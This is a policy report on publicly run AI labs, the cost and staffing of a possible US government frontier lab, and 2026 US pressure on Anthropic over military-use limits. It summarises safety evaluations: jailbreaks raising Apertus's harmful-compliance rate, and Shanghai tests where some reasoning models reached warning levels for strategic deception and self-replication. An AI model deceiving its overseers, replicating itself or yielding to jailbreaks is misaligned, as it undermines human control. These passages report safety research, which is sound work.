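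### Five public efforts and their size

Researchers usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six gives a rough count of the arithmetic operations in training. For the first version of Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the result is 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) gives a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴.

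| Effort | Who runs it | Main large model | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | 70 billion parameters (2025, updated 2026) | About 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations |
| ALIA (Spain) | A public supercomputing centre | 40 billion parameters (2025) | Roughly 2 × 10²⁴ |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | A national programme at the National University of Singapore | 120 billion parameters (2026) | Further training of an Nvidia model |
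| Falcon (Abu Dhabi) | A government research institute | 180 billion parameters (2023) | Roughly 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (China) | A government-backed research institute | 744 billion parameters (2026) | Built on a model from the private company Z.AI |

The federal blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would apply only at 10²⁶ training operations or more, about 13 times what Apertus has used. The labs in Shanghai and Singapore, which have two of the three largest models in the table, each started from a private company's model.

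### How Switzerland trained Apertus

Switzerland's two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The project most closely fits the government-owned, government-operated model, since mostly public employees and students work on it, using a public supercomputer called Alps. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips. The main training run used up to 4,096 of them and about 6 million chip-hours. Renting that much computing time would cost about $18 million, assuming a price of $3 per chip-hour. The board that oversees the federal universities has committed about 20 million Swiss francs to the wider Swiss AI Initiative for 2025 to 2028.

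The Apertus team released its first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors. Only six of the original 17 core members were still in the core team for version 1.5, although two others still contributed and all three leaders stayed. Many of those who left were probably doctoral students or junior researchers, whom universities rarely keep for long. A state lab staffed the same way would lose experience almost as fast as the Army did when it closed Frankford Arsenal.

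Apertus is "fully open", meaning that anyone can download its training data and code as well as its weights. Most of its competitors are only "open-weight", meaning that their developers publish the weights but keep the data and much of the method private. The Swiss team excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including copies of those sites made before the owners opted out. It also removed personal information and gave about 40% of the training text to languages other than English.

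### The gap in points and months

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the first version of Apertus against other models, including Llama, Qwen and OLMo. Llama, from Meta, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are privately developed, open-weight models of about the same size as Apertus. OLMo, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is fully open like Apertus but less than half its size.

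| Test (score out of 100) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
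| Harmful responses (HarmBench, lower is better) | 31.9 | 22.5 | 38.8 | 10.6 |

Apertus trailed Qwen2.5 by 17 points on general knowledge and 37 on mathematics. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 a year earlier, so Apertus was more than 12 months behind even open-weight models of its own size. Apertus scored 30.6% on the science test, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

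The lag behind the best American models was longer. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind when it came out, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). This is one engineer's estimate, but his company sells the model to clients, so he has little reason to understate its quality.

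Apertus 1.5 narrowed some of the gaps. Its 8-billion-parameter model scores 52.2 on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, when it reasons before answering, while a Qwen model of the same size scores 53.9. Apertus is still about ten points behind on reading scanned documents. Artificialy told Ibrahim that it also trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks, such as comparing and booking flights. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for a city information service, has not yet used it for clients.

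Apertus does best where private companies have little reason to compete. Bilingual judges gave its translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, an average of 77 out of 100. A larger European model, EuroLLM, scored 3.5. The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents, partly because the canton can use it without sending sensitive documents to commercial providers.

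### What the Swiss chose and what they could not afford

Apertus trails Llama, but not for lack of computing power. Meta reported using about 7 million chip-hours and 15 trillion tokens to train Llama 3.1 70B, much the same as the Swiss team used for Apertus. Before either team had trained its model to follow instructions, Llama scored 75.9 on general knowledge and Apertus scored 65.2.

Some of this gap comes from the Swiss team's choices. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus, told Ibrahim that full openness affects performance because it rules out some data. But OLMo is also fully open, and it beats Apertus on general knowledge, science and mathematics with a much smaller model. OLMo concentrates on English, so the Swiss decision to cover more than 1,800 languages probably hurt performance at least as much as the decision to publish the data. Experience may also have mattered.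 Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the competing models had been trained with reinforcement learning for mathematics and coding, while Apertus had not. The Swiss team added this training in version 1.5.

Computing power matters much more for the gap with the frontier. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", and it could hardly have done so anyway. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about this. A training run of 10²⁶ operations at the same efficiency would need about 90 million chip-hours, or nearly a year on every chip in Alps, leaving none for climate scientists or physicists.

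### ALIA, SEA-LION and Falcon

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public consortium of the Spanish government, the Catalan government and a university, develops ALIA's models. Its MareNostrum 5 supercomputer has 4,480 Nvidia H100 chips, fewer than half as many as Alps. The centre trained ALIA-40B on more than 9 trillion tokens, with an emphasis on Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on the centre's related Salamandra models, lists Catalan, Spanish and European Union recovery funds as the sources of money.

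The Swiss tests included Salamandra 7B, a smaller model related to ALIA-40B. It scored 52.4 on general knowledge and 22.7 on school mathematics, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4 and 84.5. These results don't directly apply to ALIA-40B, which is almost six times as large, but they suggest the Spanish team had more catching up to do than the Swiss team.

In 2023 AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, with up to 7 billion parameters. That December the government announced a S$70 million programme for language models suited to Southeast Asia. The team then switched to continued pre-training, which means training an existing model further on new text. SEA-LION version 4 started from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). The Gemma version was trained on about 500 billion more tokens in 11 languages, a thirtieth of what the Swiss used to train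 Apertus from scratch.

Adapting another developer's open model can bring large gains for the money. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports raising the score of the 120-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 on a Southeast Asian benchmark from 49.30 to 63.44. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote *SEA-LION* (2025), an earlier report on the project, were a team of 31. But a lab that works this way has no control over the most expensive stage of training, inherits whatever dangerous knowledge the original developer left in the model, and depends on that developer to keep publishing weights.

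Abu Dhabi once came close to the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023, using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) ranked it among the three best language models, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. They were judging their own model, and they conceded that it only neared PaLM-2-Large's performance.

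The institute did not keep that position. Its next models were much smaller, and the largest of its Falcon-H1 family in 2025 had 34 billion parameters. Abu Dhabi could have paid for larger models, but instead MGX, a state-backed investment fund, bought into OpenAI in 2024 and joined its Stargate data centre project in 2025. This made the emirate a minority shareholder in a frontier lab, without control over how that lab handles safety.

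### Safety practice at the smaller labs

Of these four, the Swiss team has published the most about safety. Before the first release, it tested its model for bias, toxic language and harmful answers, and manually prompted it for help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in rare languages. The team found nothing it thought justified a delay. While preparing version 1.5, it again ran manual tests, including for weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking.

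On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, the first Apertus did better than Llama and worse than Qwen. It did well on direct requests, complying with 10.3% of them, but that rose to 36.2% with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to train the model to resist jailbreaks, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove that training. They left that protection to whoever deploys the model. The reasoning is sound for open weights, but it means that public ownership adds no protection once the weights are public. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller model, the developers provide no output filter.

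The team also gave up some alignment to protect performance. Apertus has a charter, a public statement of principles for its behaviour, and the last training stage for version 1.5 was meant to make the model follow it more closely. On the 70-billion-parameter model this stage seemed to damage mathematical ability, so the team released the model without it. After the release, the team traced the damage to an inconsistent software setting. With the setting corrected, the stage would have improved adherence to the charter by only about 2.4%, so users lost little. But the Swiss team put benchmark scores first even though it was under no pressure from a product launch or a minister.

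Outside reviews of Apertus have mostly examined its data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (August 2026) scored the public summary of its training data, which EU law requires. The EU's AI Act imposes stricter safety duties on models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Apertus used slightly less than that and ALIA-40B far less, so the stricter duties don't automatically apply to either.

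The Technology Innovation Institute made the strongest promise. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve AI developers had published frameworks by December 2025, but the institute was not among them. A lab that has stopped building large models has less need of a framework, but the deadline for publishing one had passed in February 2025.

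### Shanghai AI Laboratory's models

The Shanghai government helped found the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020 as a public research institute. The laboratory is the strongest of the five and concentrates on science. In July 2026 it announced a platform that connects AI models to analysis tools, experimental data and automated laboratory equipment, according to the state news agency Xinhua (董 and 孙, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室发布新一代科学发现平台*).

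Developers can download two of its newer models from a national computing network. *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (赵, 2026), a September report in a Chinese science newspaper, compares them with other models. On hard mathematical proofs, Intern-S2 led the existing open models and matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had released that model early in the year, so on this skill the laboratory was roughly half a year behind a leading private lab. The other model, Atria Dawn Preview, came first on 5 of 16 tests of research, engineering and office work and second on 3 more. These were favourable comparisons from an announcement, and the lag in mathematics is weak evidence of the lag in other skills.

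Atria's results also depend heavily on a private company's work, because the laboratory built it on GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from Z.AI. Public money paid for the later stages of training, so Atria is weak evidence that a state institute could train a model of this quality from the beginning.

### The Shanghai risk framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory appears to be the only one of the five with a published framework for extreme risks. It wrote the first version with Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise in Beijing, and published it in July 2025. The framework divides risk management into six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them against the thresholds, reducing them, and governing the whole process. For each risk, analysts ask where the model will run, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

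"Yellow line" thresholds give an early warning, and "red line" thresholds mark risks that the authors consider intolerable. Together they create three zones.

| Zone | What it means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is manageable | Deploy normally and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | The model has crossed an early warning line | Strengthen protections and control deployment |
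| Red | The risk is intolerable | Suspend development, deployment or both |

The same month, the laboratory applied this scheme to recent models from several developers in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It assessed seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled research. Most were green for deception and self-replication, although some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for manipulation because they were effective at changing people's opinions.

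The biological and chemical results were the least certain. Concordia AI ran those tests, and the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. They reported this openly and called for more detailed study. In early 2026 the laboratory published a second round of work that covered five of the seven dangers in harder scenarios and tested countermeasures.

The framework is serious on paper, and its instruction to suspend work in the red zone is clearer than anything the other four have published. It is not obviously stricter than private practice, since company frameworks typically include commitments to pause. Concordia AI gives the laboratory some outside expertise, but it helped write the rules it then tested against, and it cannot order a halt. The laboratory also judges other developers' models while building its own, as the Ordnance Department did with rifles.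 No model reached the red zone in the 2025 tests, so the tests could not show whether the laboratory would suspend work.

The yellow zone is harder to reconcile with the laboratory's practice of letting anyone download its models' weights. It calls for controlled deployment, and a developer gives up most of its control when it releases the weights. The 2025 results do not show which zone Atria or Intern-S2 falls in. If either turned out to be in the yellow zone for biological weapons, the laboratory could correct later versions but could not recall the copies already downloaded.

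### Why China steers private developers

China has the money and legal power to own its leading AI developers, and it has long preferred state ownership in energy, banking and telecommunications, but private companies lead in AI. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) reported in August that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 ranked first among open models on several benchmarks and came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in coding and multi-step tasks. Moonshot, another private company, had released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The new model that state-owned China Telecom put on the national network in September has 29 billion, though its developers designed it to be small and cheap to run.

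Other public institutions also build on companies' models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with Atria. The newest model in the Zidong Taichu series, which began at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models for language. An institute in Shanghai built its largest agent model on a DeepSeek model. Z.AI itself grew out of early state-funded research at Tsinghua, a public university, and turned it into a leading product.

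Beijing's reasons can only be partly inferred, but the strongest is probably that it can get most of the control it wants without owning the labs. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. State bodies also buy small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021, one bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. Officials can also influence which chips companies buy and who gets subsidised computing.

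Private ownership also spreads the cost and risk of failure. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work. City governments have invested in Z.AI, but several cities back competing companies, so the central government does not have to choose one. Private companies can pay researchers more than a ministry can, and foreign customers may trust them more than a state enterprise. These are all reasons to expect faster progress, but they do not concern safety.

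China's example is therefore stronger evidence about feasibility. The Chinese government faces few legal obstacles to nationalizing its best labs, but so far it has judged that it gains more by leaving them in private hands. That could change if the military came to see frontier models as weapons, since China, like the United States, keeps nuclear weapons under state ownership.

Steering has produced strict rules mainly for what models may say. The registration standards deal largely with political content, discrimination and privacy, while protection against the most extreme dangers depends much more on voluntary work. Z.AI and the institute in Abu Dhabi both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) came out in November 2026, two and a half years after the commitments and about two months after Atria,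 which is built on Z.AI's weights, became available for download.

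## What a US government lab would need in computing power and staff

The US government owns no frontier AI lab, but its Department of Energy has some of the world's largest supercomputers and people who know how to run them. If the government decided to train a frontier model itself, it would probably start there.

### The Genesis Mission and the department's computers

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the computers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories, use them to train AI models for science, and build agents that can test hypotheses and automate experiments. It does not call for a general-purpose model to rival Claude or GPT. The next month, 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed agreements to take part.

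Congress had already given the department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing in less than a day and a half. The laboratories' main advantage is their data. They hold decades of experimental results, and their simulations of nuclear reactions and ageing materials produce data that no company can collect from the internet.

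The table lists the department's main computers for AI work, including two it announced in October 2025. The table compares them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same arithmetic.

| Computer | Laboratory | Main purpose | AI chips | Rough H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Nuclear weapons simulation | About 44,000 from AMD | 44,000 |
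| Aurora | Argonne | Open science | About 64,000 from Intel | 54,000 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Open science | About 38,000 from AMD | 15,000 |
| Venado | Los Alamos | National security research | About 2,500 from Nvidia | 2,500 |
| Equinox (announced 2025) | Argonne | AI for science | 10,000 from Nvidia | 25,000 |
| Solstice (announced 2025) | Argonne | AI for science | 100,000 from Nvidia | 250,000 |

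The six government machines total about 390,000 H100-equivalents. This figure uses the makers' peak speeds, so it overstates what the older machines, built mainly for simulation, could do for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than four times as much. The gap has probably grown since, because OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

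Even so, Solstice could train a large model. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the federal blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would take about two weeks at the efficiency the Swiss team achieved with Apertus. But a lab needs far more computing for the experiments that come before such a run. A long training run would also displace the other scientists who use Solstice.

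The government owns the older machines, and contractors run them along with the rest of each laboratory. The government has less control over some of the new ones. Oak Ridge is getting two more AI computers, Lux and Discovery, through a $1 billion partnership with AMD and other companies. Energy Department officials said when they announced the deal that the companies would supply the capital and the machines, the department would house the machines, and both sides would share the computing time.

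The government can own a computer without owning the models that run on it. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. CSIS warns that such partnerships give intruders more ways in. The classified weapons networks have no connection to the internet, but AI training often happens on less restricted systems. A thief looking for a company's model there might also find information related to nuclear work.

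### A budget from one company's accounts

Anthropic's accounts, which it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 before offering shares to the public, show what a frontier lab costs. In the third quarter, it had $17 billion in revenue, $17.5 billion in operating expenses and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, a year's operating expenses would be about $70 billion. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of running costs, since most of it came from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

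A state lab that sold nothing would not need all of this, because part of Anthropic's computing goes to answering customers' requests. Sacra's investor profile of Anthropic puts the quarter's computing and infrastructure bill at $9.9 billion, a little over half of all operating expenses. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion spent on computing in the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that in the previous year the company spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing for customers, a research share of about 60%.

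Without stock-based pay and charitable charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. Those two items cost $3.1 billion, the difference between that profit and the actual loss. About $2 billion of it matched employees' donations, which leaves roughly $1.1 billion for stock-based pay.

The table multiplies each item by four and estimates how much a state lab would need.

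| Yearly cost, in billions of dollars | Anthropic | State lab, low | State lab, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 39.5 | 19.7 (half) | 27.6 (70%) |
| Other running costs, including salaries | 18.2 | 6.1 (a third) | 12.1 (two thirds) |
| Pay in company shares | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 (replaced with cash) |
| Matching employees' donations | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 70.1 | 25.8 | 44.1 |

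The low estimate for computing allows for the possibility that customers used a larger share of it in the third quarter, when sales grew by 47%. The estimate in the second row is the weakest, because "other running costs" mixes researchers' salaries with sales, customer support and administration, and the fractions are a judgement. A reasonable range for a lab that sells nothing is therefore $26 billion to $44 billion a year.

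That is 13% to 22% of the federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders (2026) put at $200 billion in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. It is half to nearly nine-tenths of the Energy Department's whole budget of about $50 billion, and at least three times what its Office of Science receives. Even the low figure is close to the $27.4 billion the administration requested for nuclear weapons activities. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could afford such a lab, but the department could not pay for one by trimming its other programmes.

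Anthropic's customers covered 97% of its operating expenses in the third quarter. The company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Taxpayers would have to cover the whole cost of a government lab that had no customers. If the lab sold its models to recover some of the money, it would have to buy more computing power to serve buyers, and its managers would face the same commercial pressure as private labs to release models quickly.

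The estimate will also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Federal agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. If growth continued at that pace, spending would rise eightfold in that time. Growth may well slow before then, since that would put one company's spending above $300 billion a year. But a lab with a fixed budget could fall behind even if the budget looked generous when Congress approved it.

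### Cheaper ways to build one

Renting computers would avoid the large initial cost of building data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Two would cost $76 billion upfront. Private labs also rent most of their computing, and chips are available, since the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

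A lab that trained leading models on rented machines could still be a frontier lab, and it would still be state-owned if the government owned the model weights, code and data. But it would depend on the companies that owned the machines. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and it warns in a filing that they could put their own needs first, as reported by Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It also says in the filing that suppliers may learn about its plans from what it rents. A state lab would have the same problem, and a secret one would have more information to protect.

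The lab could also save money by staying some months behind the leaders. If the leaders' spending grows fourfold a year, matching what they spent four months ago saves about 37%, and matching what they spent a year ago saves 75%. The lab could also skip experiments that others had already shown to be useless, which matters because experiments are expensive. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of the computing budget for research and development at OpenAI and at two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

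A lab four months behind the leaders would still count as a frontier lab, since its models would be near the highest capability reached so far. It would face most of the same dangers, but it could learn from the leaders' accidents first. A lab a year behind would not count as a frontier lab, though it could still do useful research.

The cheapest way to get a capable model is to start from weights that another developer has published. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would make them awkward for an American government lab to build on. Nvidia publishes American alternatives, which Singapore's public programme has used. Either way, the lab would depend on another developer, as Singapore's programme does,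 and would not itself be a frontier lab.

If the government mainly wants to understand and test private models, it does not need to train its own. The Federation of American Scientists suggests the Software Engineering Institute, a research center with about 700 staff and an annual budget of roughly $130 million, as a guide to the size of its proposed evaluation laboratory. That budget is about 0.5% of the low estimate for a frontier lab. But such a laboratory would depend on companies for access to their models and would have no experience of training models at frontier scale.

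### Paying for computers one year at a time

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Sacra reports that about half of the total is due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045.

Federal officials cannot make promises like these on their own authority, because the Antideficiency Act bars them from committing money that Congress has not yet appropriated. Much of the Energy Department's money does not expire at the end of the year, but Congress still decides each year how much to add. A civilian agency may sign a contract for up to five years without having all the money if it sets aside enough for the first year and the estimated cost of cancelling early.

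Cancellation costs can make such a contract hard to start. Suppose a lab wants to rent $10 billion of computing a year for five years. The supplier has to build new data centres, so it would need $15 billion in compensation if the lab cancelled after the first year. The lab must have $25 billion in hand when it signs, although it will use only $10 billion of computing that year.

It could sign shorter contracts instead, but these are expensive. Anthropic says in its filing that computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, and the company blamed such purchases for most of its operating loss in the third quarter. Congress also often misses its October deadline and extends the previous year's funding for weeks or months, during which agencies generally cannot start new projects. A lab with fast-rising costs would have to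 operate on the previous year's budget during that time.

Congress can fund a programme for several years at once. In 2022 it passed a law that appropriated $50 billion over five years for the Commerce Department's semiconductor programmes. A similar law for an AI lab would let the lab sign long contracts at lower prices. Legislators would lose their yearly chance to cut off the money if the lab behaved badly, so the law would need to give someone else the power to stop it. But a director who did not have to ask for money every spring would be under less pressure to have an impressive new model ready by then.

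Long contracts also make stopping expensive. On the estimates above, a lab that halted all work for a month would leave $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion of computing idle. It could reduce the waste by using the machines for safety tests during the halt, and lawmakers could write this into the founding law.

### What the government could pay

Most US civil servants cannot earn more than about $197,000 a year. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice that, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

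A contractor-run laboratory such as Los Alamos can pay more, but federal law limits how much of any contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse, and the limit for 2025 was $671,000. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need, so a contractor could legally pay a few researchers more. In practice, the national laboratories pay most of their scientists salaries much closer to the civil service cap than to company pay.

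Matching ordinary company pay would add little to the budget. A thousand researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, or 2% to 4% of the estimated total. The objection would be political, since each researcher would earn two and a half times the president's salary. Congress can allow such pay. The Tennessee Valley Authority is exempt from the civil service pay scale and has paid its chief executive about $10 million a year. In 2020, however, President Trump called that pay ridiculous and fired the chair of the authority's board. The authority earns its own money by selling electricity, so high pay would be harder to defend at a lab without customers.

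Schneier and Sanders want the pay of researchers at nationalized labs "aligned to the civil service", and they accept that people who dislike this will leave. Their plan assumes that the companies have already failed in the financial markets, so those who leave might find few better-paid jobs. If rivals were still growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2026, a lab that cut its newly acquired researchers' pay by 80% would probably lose many of them.

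### Why some experts avoid government, and why some join

Lockwood argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that pay is only part of the problem. Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, was responding to a 2024 paper from Vanderbilt University that called for the government to build its own chips, data centres and models. The paper raised the hope of "a more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood replied that no such people exist in AI, and that experts will keep leaving government until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

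Part of this fits the history of Los Alamos, where scientists who had long accepted modest pay turned against their director after the 2004 stand-down. Lockwood prefers partnership and points out that the Energy Department has built leading supercomputers with contractors and technology companies for decades. That is a good argument against making everything in-house, including chips, but a weaker one against a contractor-run AI lab, which would itself be such a partnership.

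The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that governments can hire AI experts. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of its predecessor in June 2023, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The institute has since built a technical staff of more than 100. Its senior hires have included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. It has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, and the top salary, about $190,000, is slightly below the American civil service pay cap.

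The institute attracted people without meeting the first of Lockwood's conditions, apparently by meeting the other two. Staff could test unreleased models from several companies, publish much of what they found and advise ministers directly. The institute could also hire faster than most of the British civil service. Many staff also joined because they worried about AI's dangers, and few employers offered work on that problem at the time.

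A state frontier lab might not be able to hire as easily as the institute. Both need people who can find faults in models, but a frontier lab also needs hundreds of engineers who can keep enormous training runs working, and companies pay those engineers very well. Some researchers who would test dangerous models for a government might refuse to build them for one, particularly if the military were the main user. A serious commitment to safety would make it easier for the lab to recruit people to find faults, and its reputation might also help it recruit engineers.

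### What a seized lab might lose

A government could try to avoid the hiring problem by taking over a lab that already has its staff. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of such a lab, makes the most detailed case against this. Its argument rests on tacit knowledge, which people have but have never written down. A government can seize chips, data and model weights, but not a researcher's sense of which experiment to run next or why an apparently healthy training run is about to fail.

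This knowledge is unusually valuable in AI because no lab has a reliable method for building a better model. The people who have this knowledge can also leave easily. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and many leading researchers are already rich enough to turn down a pay rise. Some have given up money on principle, including the senior OpenAI employees who left over safety and founded Anthropic.

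The essay then describes a hypothetical case in which the government forces a lab to remove safety behaviour from a model. Staff stop working late and write more cautious memos, so the job takes twice as long. Within a month three or four important people leave, probably starting with those who work on making models behave as intended. Their managers reorganise the teams, which slows everyone else. Investors and customers become nervous, and rivals recruit the people who remain. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

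Each step is plausible, but the essay gives no real case where they all happened. Its best evidence is Meta, which hired top researchers from competitors for tens of millions of dollars each and, as of early 2026, had not regained a place among the leading American labs. That suggests a good team is worth more than its members are separately. The collapse in the scenario also begins with an order that many employees think is wrong. A takeover that kept the same managers, pay and safety rules might lose fewer people, and one that made the safety rules stricter could attract some.

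A lab without customers would also have less feedback for improving its models. According to jhallard, developers see where a model fails when people use it, and this information helps train the next one. A secret government lab would get such feedback only from its own staff and perhaps some federal agencies.

The essay also gives the best counterargument to its own case, which is that a government that waits a few years might find a takeover much easier than it would be now. Every leading lab is trying to automate AI research, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this the company's core business plan. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives supervise mostly automated research looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments have long experience of managing.

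Researchers who can quit make it harder for a government to take over a lab, but they are also among the few people who can refuse a dangerous order or tell outsiders about it. The lab that a government could most easily control would have the fewest such researchers, and so would lose some of this protection.

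## What the US government asked of private AI labs in 2026

In 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to drop limits on military use of its models. It also pressed Anthropic and other labs to delay releases and pause some research. These demands are the best recent evidence of how the current administration would run its own frontier lab, although a later administration might behave differently.

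### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

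In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave partly technical reasons for the limits, saying that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or change or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

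Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He said the company's leaders had suggested that the military call them in real time if it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

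The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations", because elected leaders, not companies, are accountable for war. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason for what the government did next.

### The ultimatum and the court cases

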